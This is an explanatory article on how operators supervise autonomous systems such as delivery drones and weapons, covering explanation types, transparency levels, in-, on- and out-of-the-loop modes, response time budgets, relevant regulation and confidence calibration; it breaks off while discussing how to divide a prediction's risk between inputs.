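# Explanations, predictions and human supervision in autonomous systems: what operators are told and how well they use it under time pressure

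## Predictions, explanations and supervision: the basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person commanding each one. Autopilots, driver-assistance systems and delivery drones are all autonomous to some degree. Most have an operator, a person such as a pilot, driver, controller or reviewer who supervises the system. Operators rarely see the calculations behind an action. They have to judge whether the system is right from a display, which may show anything from a red light to a few sentences of text. An explanation is human-readable information about why a system predicted, advised or did something.

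Two fields of research are relevant here. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has covered alarms and cockpit automation for decades. Explainable AI (XAI), a younger branch of computer science, develops ways to explain the outputs of models too complex for a person to read directly.

### A drone changes its destination

Suppose a delivery drone is carrying a parcel to a customer's garden when the headwind strengthens. Its software calculates that the battery will probably run too low before the drone arrives, so it turns the drone towards a nearer landing place, Site B. A message appears on the screen of a supervisor several kilometres away, who is also watching other drones.

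Drones of this kind exist. Amazon says that its Prime Air delivery drones can end a flight early because of sudden high wind, a cell tower outage or several failures in redundant systems. Cameras and radar scan the ground for people, animals and obstacles, and the onboard navigation system can make the landing decision by itself while a team monitors every flight path. *Safe to Fly?* (Taye, Coursey and colleagues, 2025) addresses the battery problem with software that forecasts in flight whether a drone's battery will last. In a delivery scenario in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, the battery drained unexpectedly, and the software detected the shortfall and rerouted the drone to a predefined emergency landing site.

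The example contains a prediction, a decision, an explanation and a response, and each can go wrong by itself. The prediction is a statement about the future, here that the drone will reach the garden with 9% of its charge if it stays on its present course. The decision is the choice of an action based on that figure, here to land at Site B. Engineers can build the two separately. In the software of Taye and colleagues, a physics-based model estimates how much power the flight will draw, a neural network estimates how the battery's voltage will fall, and the software uses both estimates to decide whether to continue the flight or reroute it. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a survey of displays for people who work with autonomous machines, also lists prediction, decision and action as separate functions. A supervisor can therefore object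 to the prediction, perhaps because the wind is about to drop, or accept it and still object to the decision because a football match has just started at Site B.

The explanation is the information that the supervisor gets about the prediction or the decision. The decision may be easy to explain because the delivery company requires at least 15% charge on arrival and 9% is below that. The prediction is harder to explain when the 9% came from a neural network, and explaining it requires separate methods. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. A message can be unfaithful even when the diversion is sound, for instance if it attributes the forecast to wind when the forecast was based on a battery temperature reading. Kong and colleagues distinguish between making a model explainable, turning its reasons into text, images or speech, and fitting the result to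 a particular user's task. Even a correct calculation may reach the supervisor as a chart that nobody can read in the time available.

The response is what the supervisor then does: accept the diversion, cancel it, choose another site, or do nothing. On many systems, doing nothing has the same effect as accepting.

### What the message can contain

One scheme for sorting such messages comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the SAT model, which describes a display by its transparency: how much it shows of a system's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes. They started from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The SAT levels apply those steps to the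 machine:

- Level 1 covers what the system is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers why: the reasoning behind the actions and the constraints that shaped them.
- Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those projections.

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues (2014) dropped that requirement for transparency. They suggested that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3), and can decide well enough without the reasoning (level 2). They offered this as an illustration of their model, not as an experimental result. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*,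 adapted the levels to AI models as answers to "what", "why" and "what if" questions, and found that much of the XAI literature falls at level 2. If Chen and colleagues are right, hurried operators can most easily do without the kind of information that XAI methods most often supply.

Here is the drone's message in eight forms, each with its SAT level. The reading times are estimates, rounded up, and assume a supervisor who is already looking at the message and reads four words a second.

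| Kind of feedback | The drone's message | Question it answers | Reading time (estimate) | SAT level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | BATTERY ALARM | Is something wrong? | 1 second | 1 |
| Graded warning | Battery: warning, level 2 of 3 | How serious is it? | 2 seconds | 1 |
| Confidence | Charge will fall below the minimum: 80% likely | How likely is the prediction to be right? | 2 seconds | 3 |
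| Attribution | Extra battery use: headwind 70%, parcel 20%, cold 10% | Which inputs produced the prediction? | 3 seconds | 2 |
| Rule | Rule: divert if charge on arrival would fall below 15% | Which condition led to the decision? | 3 seconds | 2 |
| Counterfactual | With a headwind below 6 m/s, the flight would have continued | What would have had to differ? | 3 seconds | 3 |
| Projected outcome | Landing at Site B in 3 minutes with 20% charge | What will happen next? | 3 seconds | 3 |
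| Written reason | A headwind is draining the battery faster than planned, so the drone is diverting to Site B and should land there in three minutes | What is happening, why, and what follows? | 6 seconds | 1, 2 and 3 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Sanneman and Shah put counterfactual explanations at level 3, but the 2014 model does not mention them. They also move a system's goals from level 1 to level 2, reasoning that a goal helps to explain an action. Chen and colleagues list a system's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. The levels work better as a designer's checklist than as a measuring scale, and two displays described as "level 2" in different experiments may have little in common. In a later review, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) judged the model still effective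 for shared understanding and well-adjusted trust, though some of them had helped create it.

Simple systems already use several rows of the table. According to *failsafe scenarios*, a manual page by the drone maker Wingtra, the drone issues a warning when the wind exceeds 8 metres per second for more than 10 seconds and returns home automatically when it exceeds 12 metres per second for 30 seconds. Stating the rule and the wind speed is a complete and faithful explanation, because nothing else determines the response.

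Confidence information is brief but easy to misread. The drone's 80% chance of falling below the minimum is also a 20% chance of arriving with enough charge, and Chen and colleagues cited research in which people chose differently when the same odds were presented as a loss instead of a success. Extreme values can also mislead, since a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight as a percentage but fivefold as odds, from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. Chen and colleagues tentatively advised using ranges or graphics rather than bare numbers, but acknowledged that the evidence on how best to show uncertainty conflicted.

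Software can also show its reasons graphically. One design they describe draws vehicles on a map as icons, larger if they can reach the target sooner and fainter if they lack the equipment for the task. An operator can then see at a glance why the software passed over the nearest vehicle, which is level 2 information that takes almost no time to read.

The supervisor needs about 20 seconds just to read all eight messages, before checking a map or thinking about Site B. *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* (Kaber, 2018) reports alarm-handling times from a drone-control simulation with 48 participants, all new to the task. Participants took 17.5 seconds on average to rank alarms by priority with a stripped-down display that reported only the failure. The average fell to 11.3 seconds with a standard display, whose messages gave the priority, the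 cause and a suggested solution in words, and to 7.8 seconds with colour and symbol coding.

The time to fix an alarm followed a different pattern. It was 6.6 seconds with the stripped-down display and 6.4 with the written cause and solution, which was not a statistically significant difference. It fell to 3.8 seconds only when the display highlighted the suggested solution. So how the information was presented mattered at least as much as whether it was there. But these times measure how quickly people acted on a suggestion, and people can also act quickly on a wrong one.

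### Who acts first

The time a supervisor has to respond depends partly on who must act before the drone turns. An operator in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. An operator on the loop can stop or change an action, but the system otherwise goes ahead without approval. An operator out of the loop cannot intervene at the moment the system acts.

In the first case, the drone holds its course and keeps using charge until the supervisor accepts Site B. In the second, it turns at once, and the supervisor can cancel. In the third, the supervisor finds out about the landing and can only send someone to collect the drone. The same message is a request in the first case, a notice in the second and a record in the third, and each requires something different from the supervisor.

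Descriptions of real systems do not always make the mode of supervision clear. Amazon does not specify whether its monitoring team can cancel a landing the drone has chosen, so the operators might be on the loop or out of it. Standard F2849-10, from the standards organisation ASTM, requires an uncrewed aircraft entering "divert mode" to notify the pilot in command automatically which alternate airfield it is set to use. This notice is level 1 information. Whether the pilot can act on it depends on the mode of supervision and how far away the airfield is.

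### Accepting wrong advice, rejecting right advice

Overreliance (also called misuse in the human factors literature) is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance (disuse) is rejecting correct advice. If the headwind reading came from a broken sensor and the supervisor lets the drone divert, that is overreliance, and the parcel arrives late. If the battery really is failing and the supervisor cancels the diversion, that is underreliance, and the drone may come down on a road. The two errors are rarely equally serious, and which is worse depends on the task.

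Chen and colleagues add an easily overlooked case, in which the operator correctly rejects wrong advice but then makes another wrong choice. For example, a supervisor might reject Site B after spotting a football match there, but then send the drone to a car park full of people.

A drone's silence is also a form of advice, because it implies that all is well, and a supervisor may wrongly believe it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes compliance, which is agreeing with an alert, from reliance, which is agreeing with the absence of one. Many false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to alerts slowly or not at all, whereas missed events reduce reliance, so people are less willing to take silence as reassurance.

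A supervisor needs to know more than how reliable the system is. If the drones propose 100 diversions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, a supervisor who accepts them all makes 80 right calls. A second supervisor knows that one proposal in five is wrong and so rejects one in five, but cannot tell which ones are wrong. On average, this supervisor accepts 64 of the 80 right proposals and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, making 68 right calls, 12 fewer than the first. Patton notes that, in practice, operators often fail to recognise correct recommendations, which makes the human and the machine together less accurate than the machine alone.

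The cases differ in the hit rate, which is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. The first supervisor's rates are 100% and 0%, and the second's are 80% and 20%. Neither supervisor can tell a good diversion from a bad one, because each accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice. Feedback that only makes people more willing to accept advice raises the hit rate and lowers the correct rejection rate, and feedback that only makes them warier does the reverse.

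Many studies report neither figure and instead measure how much participants say they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Acting on the system's advice is a behaviour, which researchers call dependence. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation between them across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast with reliability as dependence did.

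This finding casts doubt on a link in the SAT model. Chen and colleagues expected transparency to improve performance because a clearer display would help operators match their trust to the system's reliability, and appropriate trust would lead to appropriate use. Their table of outcomes pairs misuse with "overtrust" and disuse with "distrust", as though each behaviour revealed the attitude. If trust and use are only loosely related, a display could bring trust ratings into line with reliability without changing much of what operators do.

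Even if trust scores correlated perfectly with dependence, they would not show whether operators depend on the system appropriately. Dependence counts every acceptance, right or wrong, so an operator with a high trust score might accept only the good diversions or all of them. A rise in trust is also not always desirable. Chen and colleagues stated that they did not expect trust to increase with transparency, since a clear view of an unreliable system should lower it.

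Tests of understanding come closer, but they don't measure the decision itself. Sanneman and Shah recommend freezing a simulation at random moments and asking participants what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A supervisor could answer every question about the diversion correctly and still fail to stop it when it is wrong. The evidence that matters most comes from studies that give people both right and wrong advice, preferably under a time limit, and record how they respond to each. These studies should be used to judge whether the feedback helps a person tell right advice from wrong in the time available.

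## What in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop supervision require

The quickest way to tell which of the three modes a system uses is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. The answer also affects the consequences of a late reply and what an explanation is useful for.

| Mode | If the operator does nothing | What a late answer costs | Main use of an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
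| In the loop | The system does not act | A needed action comes late or never | Checking a proposal before the act |
| On the loop | The system acts | A wrong action goes ahead | Noticing that something needs stopping |
| Out of the loop | The system acts | Nothing, because no answer was possible | Reviewing the act and redesigning the system |

Requiring approval is often the safest arrangement for an act that nobody can undo. But if the delivery drone has to wait for approval and its battery forecast is right, it may come down before reaching either the garden or Site B. When engineers choose the default, they also choose which mistake an absent operator makes. A system that needs approval leaves correct advice unused, which is underreliance, while one that proceeds unless the operator objects may act on wrong advice, which is overreliance.

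### From control loops to weapons

The loop in these terms is a control loop. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Someone steering a boat by hand watches the heading, corrects it, and watches again, and so is part of the loop. In supervisory control, a computer runs the loop, while a person sets its goals, monitors it, and intervenes occasionally.

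Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT worked out how a person could supervise an underwater robot in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). A sound signal takes about two-thirds of a second to cross a kilometre of water, and the reply takes just as long, so a pilot steering the robot directly is always correcting an old position. It makes sense to leave the fast corrections to the robot and the slower choices to the pilot. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person entirely.

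*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is in-the-loop supervision. At level 6, it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts, which is on-the-loop supervision. From level 7 upwards, it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it informs the person afterwards. The levels match the supervision modes only loosely, because the scale does not consider whether an act can be undone. A drone that turns at once and then reports the turn is at level 7, but its supervisor is still on the loop as long as the drone can turn back.

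The popular wording comes largely from the debate about weapons. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which sorted robotic weapons by whether a person commands each use of force (in the loop), can override it (on the loop), or has no part in it (out of the loop). The report also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter. Two days later, the Pentagon issued the first version of its policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the policy's categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

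Usage of these terms still varies. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story on NDTV, describes a new US targeting doctrine in which "human in the loop" means that a person initiates each action. The doctrine also covers future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Software that proposes a target and waits for approval fits neither description well, because the software starts the process but a person still decides.

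### How one machine changes mode

Few machines operate under a single mode of supervision. Parasuraman and his co-authors divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree. Our drone might measure the wind and forecast its charge without any human involvement, need approval to change its destination, and then fly the new route under a supervisor who can halt it. If a bird crosses its path, it has to swerve before anyone could answer a message, so the supervisor is out of the loop for that manoeuvre.

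In the 2000 model, the choice of level for each function depends first on how it affects the people involved, including their workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then on the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. By that standard, a company could reasonably automate the battery forecast fully but still require a person to approve the landing site, because a mistake there could hurt someone.

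The mode can also change from one moment to the next. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), AI takes control of many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine for the last 500 metres of their approach. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers that distance in 20 seconds. A person may have picked the target and steered most of the way, but can still call off the attack only if the drone's design allows it and the radio link works. Jamming often breaks that link near the front. A civilian drone that loses its connection can also pass abruptly from on-the-loop to out-of-the-loop supervision, with no change to its software.

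Saying that a system has "a human in the loop" means little without specifying which function the human is involved in and when. The Pentagon told Bloomberg, as NDTV reported, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the strength of that commitment depends on which decisions count as critical.

### The time budget

A veto is worth something only if the operator can use it in time. The condition is simple:

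time available > time to notice + time to read + time to decide + time to act

Suppose the drone sends notice of its diversion 12 seconds before the supervisor's last chance to cancel it. The written reason in the previous section's table is 24 words long and takes 6 seconds to read at four words a second. If the supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice the message and 1 second to press the button, 3 seconds remain for the decision. That may be enough time to recall that Site B is closed on Saturdays, but not to open a camera view and look for people on the grass. If the supervisor was busy with another drone and took 5 seconds to notice the message, no time would be left to decide.

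The time needed also varies, so an average within the window can mislead. If response times were normally distributed with a mean of 11 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about 37% of responses would come after the 12-second window had closed. Designers should therefore find out what share of responses arrive in time, for tired supervisors as well as fresh ones.

A designer can shorten the message. "Landing at Site B in 3 minutes with 20% charge" takes 3 seconds to read and leaves 6 for the decision, but it doesn't tell the supervisor why the drone is diverting. The designer can also send the message earlier. One minute more would give the supervisor 72 seconds instead of 12, but the earlier battery forecast would rest on less evidence and will raise more false alarms. The drone could also begin with an easily reversed step, such as circling, to keep the choice of landing site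 open while the supervisor reads.

The time budget also applies when the supervisor must approve an action, but the deadline is then set by the drone's battery rather than by the software, which sets it when the supervisor has a veto. If the supervisor doesn't approve in time, the drone loses its chance to reach Site B.

### Several vehicles at once

The supervisor in our example is watching other drones too. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced the idea of fan-out, the number of robots that one person can serve. A common version of the formula, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), is:

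fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it once. If each drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can supervise, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. The added 1 counts the drone receiving attention while the other four fly unattended.

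Adding the written reason and the attribution from the earlier table, which together take 9 seconds to read, raises interaction time from 15 to 24 seconds. Fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 24 + 1, or 3.5, so the supervisor can safely handle three drones instead of five. The reading might make up for this loss if it helped the supervisor give better instructions, so that each drone could then fly alone for longer. To get back to five drones, neglect time would have to rise from 60 to 96 seconds.

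Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. A headwind over a whole district could make all five need it at once. If the supervisor spent 15 seconds on each, the last drone would wait a minute, and at 24 seconds each it would wait 96 seconds. If every drone allowed 12 seconds for a veto, the supervisor would be on the loop for the first diversion but out of the loop for the other four, because their veto periods would end before the supervisor turned to them.

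Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added such waiting to the model, including the time a vehicle spends in a queue, the time an operator needs to catch up on its situation, and the delay before an operator who has lost track of events realises that a vehicle needs help. In their simulation, waiting cut the estimated number of vehicles by up to 67%, and lost awareness caused most of the delay. They also modelled on-the-loop supervision, in which the system is highly automated and operators step in only when they object. This should nearly eliminate queues, but capacity still fell by 36%.

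### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) uses "out of the loop" to describe a person who has lost awareness, whereas out-of-the-loop supervision describes what the system lets a person do. A supervisor with full power to stop a drone can be out of the loop in the paper's sense after an hour of watching uneventful flights. An engineer who reviews landings the next morning has no power over them but may understand each one well.

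Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, an early kind of AI that followed written rules. Across five conditions, participants decided alone, received advice, approved the system's choice, could veto it, or left everything to it. Then the system failed and they had to decide for themselves. Participants who had used full automation decided more slowly and understood their situation less well than those who had decided alone. Their understanding of what the facts meant suffered more than their grasp of the facts themselves. The loss was smaller among participants who had kept some control over the decisions.

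The two researchers attribute the problem mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. A person working out a route has to relate one fact to another, which isn't necessary when watching a machine do it. Complacency, poorer feedback and the gradual loss of skill can add to the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had already described how automation takes away the practice operators will need when it fails, and how the cases they then have to handle tend to be the difficult ones.

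Later work is divided on how general the effect is. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that more automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find that pattern among professional operators in realistic nuclear plant simulators, as they report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Experienced crews with a rich set of instruments may stay better informed than volunteers who have just learned a simple task.

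The decision therefore takes longest when the operator has been least involved. A supervisor who has followed the wind all afternoon may need 3 seconds to judge a diversion. One who has not thought about the wind must first work out where the drone is, what it is carrying and what else is within range. An explanation could supply part of that background, but the operator would have to read it within the same 12 seconds.

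### What an explanation is for in each mode

An operator in the loop needs an explanation that lets them check a proposal before the system acts. The most useful reasons are those the operator can compare with something outside the system. "Headwind 11 metres per second" lets the supervisor check a weather station or another drone a street away. "80% likely" is quicker to read but gives the supervisor nothing to compare it with. If the last 200 proposals were sound, though, reading the next one seems a waste of time, and the supervisor may start to press "accept" from habit, which leaves them in the loop only formally.

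An operator on the loop has to notice a problem before any explanation can help. Most of the time the right response is to do nothing, so an operator who is shown a stream of reasons for sound actions will learn to ignore them. The display has to make the exceptional action stand out, show what it will lead to, and show how many seconds remain to stop it. The full reason can be one click away; Chen and colleagues suggest that a hurried operator may manage without it.

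When the operator is out of the loop, a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a single landing, so completeness and accuracy matter more than brevity. The record must contain the information the software had at the time, including readings that later turned out to be wrong. An unfaithful explanation can leave the real fault uncorrected. If a diversion caused by a faulty battery thermometer is logged as caused by wind, engineers may spend a month improving the wind forecast and leave the same thermometer in every drone in the fleet.

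In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Influence of AI Autonomy on AI Explainability Levels in Human-AI Teams Using a Mixed Methods Approach*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024) varied how much an AI teammate explained and how much autonomy it had, then asked participants how trustworthy and competent it seemed. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants rated the teammate that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent. In later design sessions, participants tied the value of an explanation to their need to know. What they wanted explained, and when, depended on what the team needed at that point.

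The ratings are weak evidence about supervision because they record impressions, and trust ratings track behavior only loosely, as the previous section described. A system that communicates little may seem competent because it rarely reports its uncertainty, which would also make its errors harder to catch. The design sessions are more useful, since they suggest that people do not want a fixed amount of explanation for each level of autonomy. A supervisor who has to approve a landing site needs a different message from a colleague who only needs to know when the drone will be back.

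### What the rules ask

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has separate articles on explanation before, during and after use. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or serves as a safety component in certain products. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and any means the system has of explaining its output.

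Article 14 concerns the time of use. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to that task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure

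The article does not prescribe a mode, so either a person who approves each decision or a person with a stop button could satisfy it. It comes closest to requiring approval of each decision in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article does not set a minimum time for the overseer to respond or a share of errors that the overseer must catch.

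Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to help make a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is meant for reviewing and challenging the decision long after the operator has acted, and the person who receives it may never have seen the operator's screen.

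These duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

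Articles 13 and 14 also do not apply directly to many of the systems in this field. Separate safety laws govern cars and civil drones, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. The Act entirely exempts systems used only for military purposes.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement in advance, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The directive therefore permits a weapon that selects and attacks targets with nobody in the loop at that moment, if it has passed the required tests and reviews. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term and argued that no single level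 of judgement suits every weapon or situation.

The directive sets only brief requirements for what operators should see. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This is mostly level 1 information in the SAT model. The directive does not require the interface to display a reason for each target.

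Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review for an urgent military need. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one at a time. The extra review is therefore not required in some of the cases where operators have the least time. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to make the reviews transparent, limit the waivers, and adopt national law and a treaty on such weapons.

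The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in September, but no new text had surfaced publicly by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest available. The directive may change soon, or it may already have been revised without publication, since the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which describes an operator on the loop better than one who approves each act.

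Congress may write the older phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". There is still no binding international rule. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pressed for one, but Mother Jones reports that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Decisions there require unanimity, and the delegates agreed only to work on proposals for two more years.

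### When the human check does not work

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules of this kind can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government, where software may advise on bail or welfare payments. Drawing on experiments and field studies, Green argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. They accept bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve when given an explanation.

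His second objection is that promising a person will check the output makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software that it could not have defended without that promise. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who clicked "accept". The drone company could do the same, pointing to its trained supervisor, stop button and written reasons, even though the 12-second window made the button nearly useless.

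One reply to Green is that people in the loop do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles, including taking responsibility, slowing a process down, keeping it going when the machine fails, and treating the affected person with dignity. A supervisor who rarely spots a wrong diversion may still be the one who phones the fire brigade when a drone comes down on a road. This answers Green only in part, because Crootof, Kaminski and Price also want lawmakers to say which role they intend and design for it, and most of the provisions above are plainly meant to catch errors.

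In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue instead that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. On this view, a check fails because one of these conditions is missing, and the remedy is to supply it. The drone supervisor has a button and presumably means well, but has too little time to use either the power or the knowledge. Sometimes a shorter message or an earlier warning will solve this, but when no display could, it is false to call the supervisor a safeguard.

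Green would put the burden of proof on the institution rather than remove people from the process. An agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and submit both to public review before it starts. He was writing about decisions that can take hours or days, but his requirement for evidence suits faster systems well, because their deadlines are easy to reproduce in a simulator. The drone company could give its supervisors a mix of right and wrong diversions, with the real 12 seconds and their usual number of drones, and count how many of each kind they stop.

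## How a reason is attached to a single prediction

Software has to calculate a confidence figure or a reason before displaying it to the supervisor. Many methods do this by changing the model's inputs, running it again and comparing the outputs, without examining its internal workings.

A version of the drone's forecast with only two inputs, the headwind and the condition of the battery, is enough to show how they work. The output is the risk that the drone will miss its landing site, the customer's garden, because its charge runs out on the way. Suppose the model predicts the following:

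| Headwind | Battery | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 0.10 |
| Strong | Usual | 0.30 |
| Usual | Weak | 0.20 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.70 |

Today the headwind is strong and the battery is weak, so the risk is 0.70. In this version the drone diverts whenever the risk exceeds 0.25, so it turns towards Site B.

### Confidence and calibration

The 0.70 is already a measure of confidence, but it is only useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as its probabilities imply. About 70% of all flights with a predicted risk of 0.70 should then fall short.

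To check this, engineers collect past forecasts with known outcomes, sort them into bins by predicted risk, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of flights that really fell short. Plotting one against the other gives a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (flights in bin ÷ all flights) × |share that fell short − average forecast|

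Suppose 600 flights had an average forecast of 0.20 and 18% of them fell short, while 400 had an average forecast of 0.70 and 60% fell short. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052, so the forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average. The ECE depends partly on how the engineers group the forecasts into bins, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that it tends to overestimate the true error.

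The drone company also can't observe whether a drone that diverts at 0.70 would have reached the garden, so it lacks outcomes for the flights that matter most. It would have to get this data from simulations, or from test flights over an empty field, where the drone can continue despite the warning.

Engineers can correct an overconfident model with temperature scaling, which takes little computation. The method divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A constant of 2 would turn a risk of 0.70 into about 0.60. Engineers choose the constant that best fits a set of cases kept back from training. *VOLTA* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues (2017) with popularising both the ECE for neural networks and temperature scaling.

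The repair holds only for cases like those. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) states the usual assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Calibration can worsen when that assumption fails, as Chen (2026) shows with *RoboJev*, a model that watches a robot's attempt at a task and estimates the probability that it succeeded. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.032 on a familiar type of robot but 0.148 on robots and laboratories absent from its robot training. This is one preprint by one researcher, but the pattern is to be expected. If a drone model is calibrated on summer deliveries, its probabilities can be badly wrong in the first ice storm, and a 0.70 will look the same on the operator's display.

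A good average can also hide errors on familiar cases. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.70 for each of 200 flights, half of them between tall buildings and half over open fields. If 90 of the city flights and 50 of the country flights fall short, the overall rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but it understates the risk in the city by 20 percentage points and overstates it in the country by the same amount. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for this kind of cancellation in 12 language models on four benchmarks and found it in many of the combinations, though not all. Their method searches for the badly calibrated groups without anyone having to name them beforehand.

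A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. If one flight in ten falls short, a model that gives every flight a risk of 0.10 is calibrated but useless, because it doesn't identify which flights need to divert.

Some systems output a range instead of one probability, such as "between 4% and 14% charge on arrival", with a guarantee that 90% of such ranges will contain the true value. The guarantee doesn't require the data to follow a particular distribution, but in its standard form it does require new flights to resemble the old ones. It too holds on average rather than for the flight on the screen. Experiments with uncrewed vehicles have examined whether any of these figures helps an operator decide.

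### Dividing the risk between wind and battery

With both inputs at their usual values the risk would be 0.10, so the supervisor may want to know how much of the rise to 0.70 comes from the wind and how much from the battery. Strong wind alone adds 0.20 and a weak battery alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60. Changing one input at a time therefore leaves 0.30 unassigned, because that part appears only when both conditions are present, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

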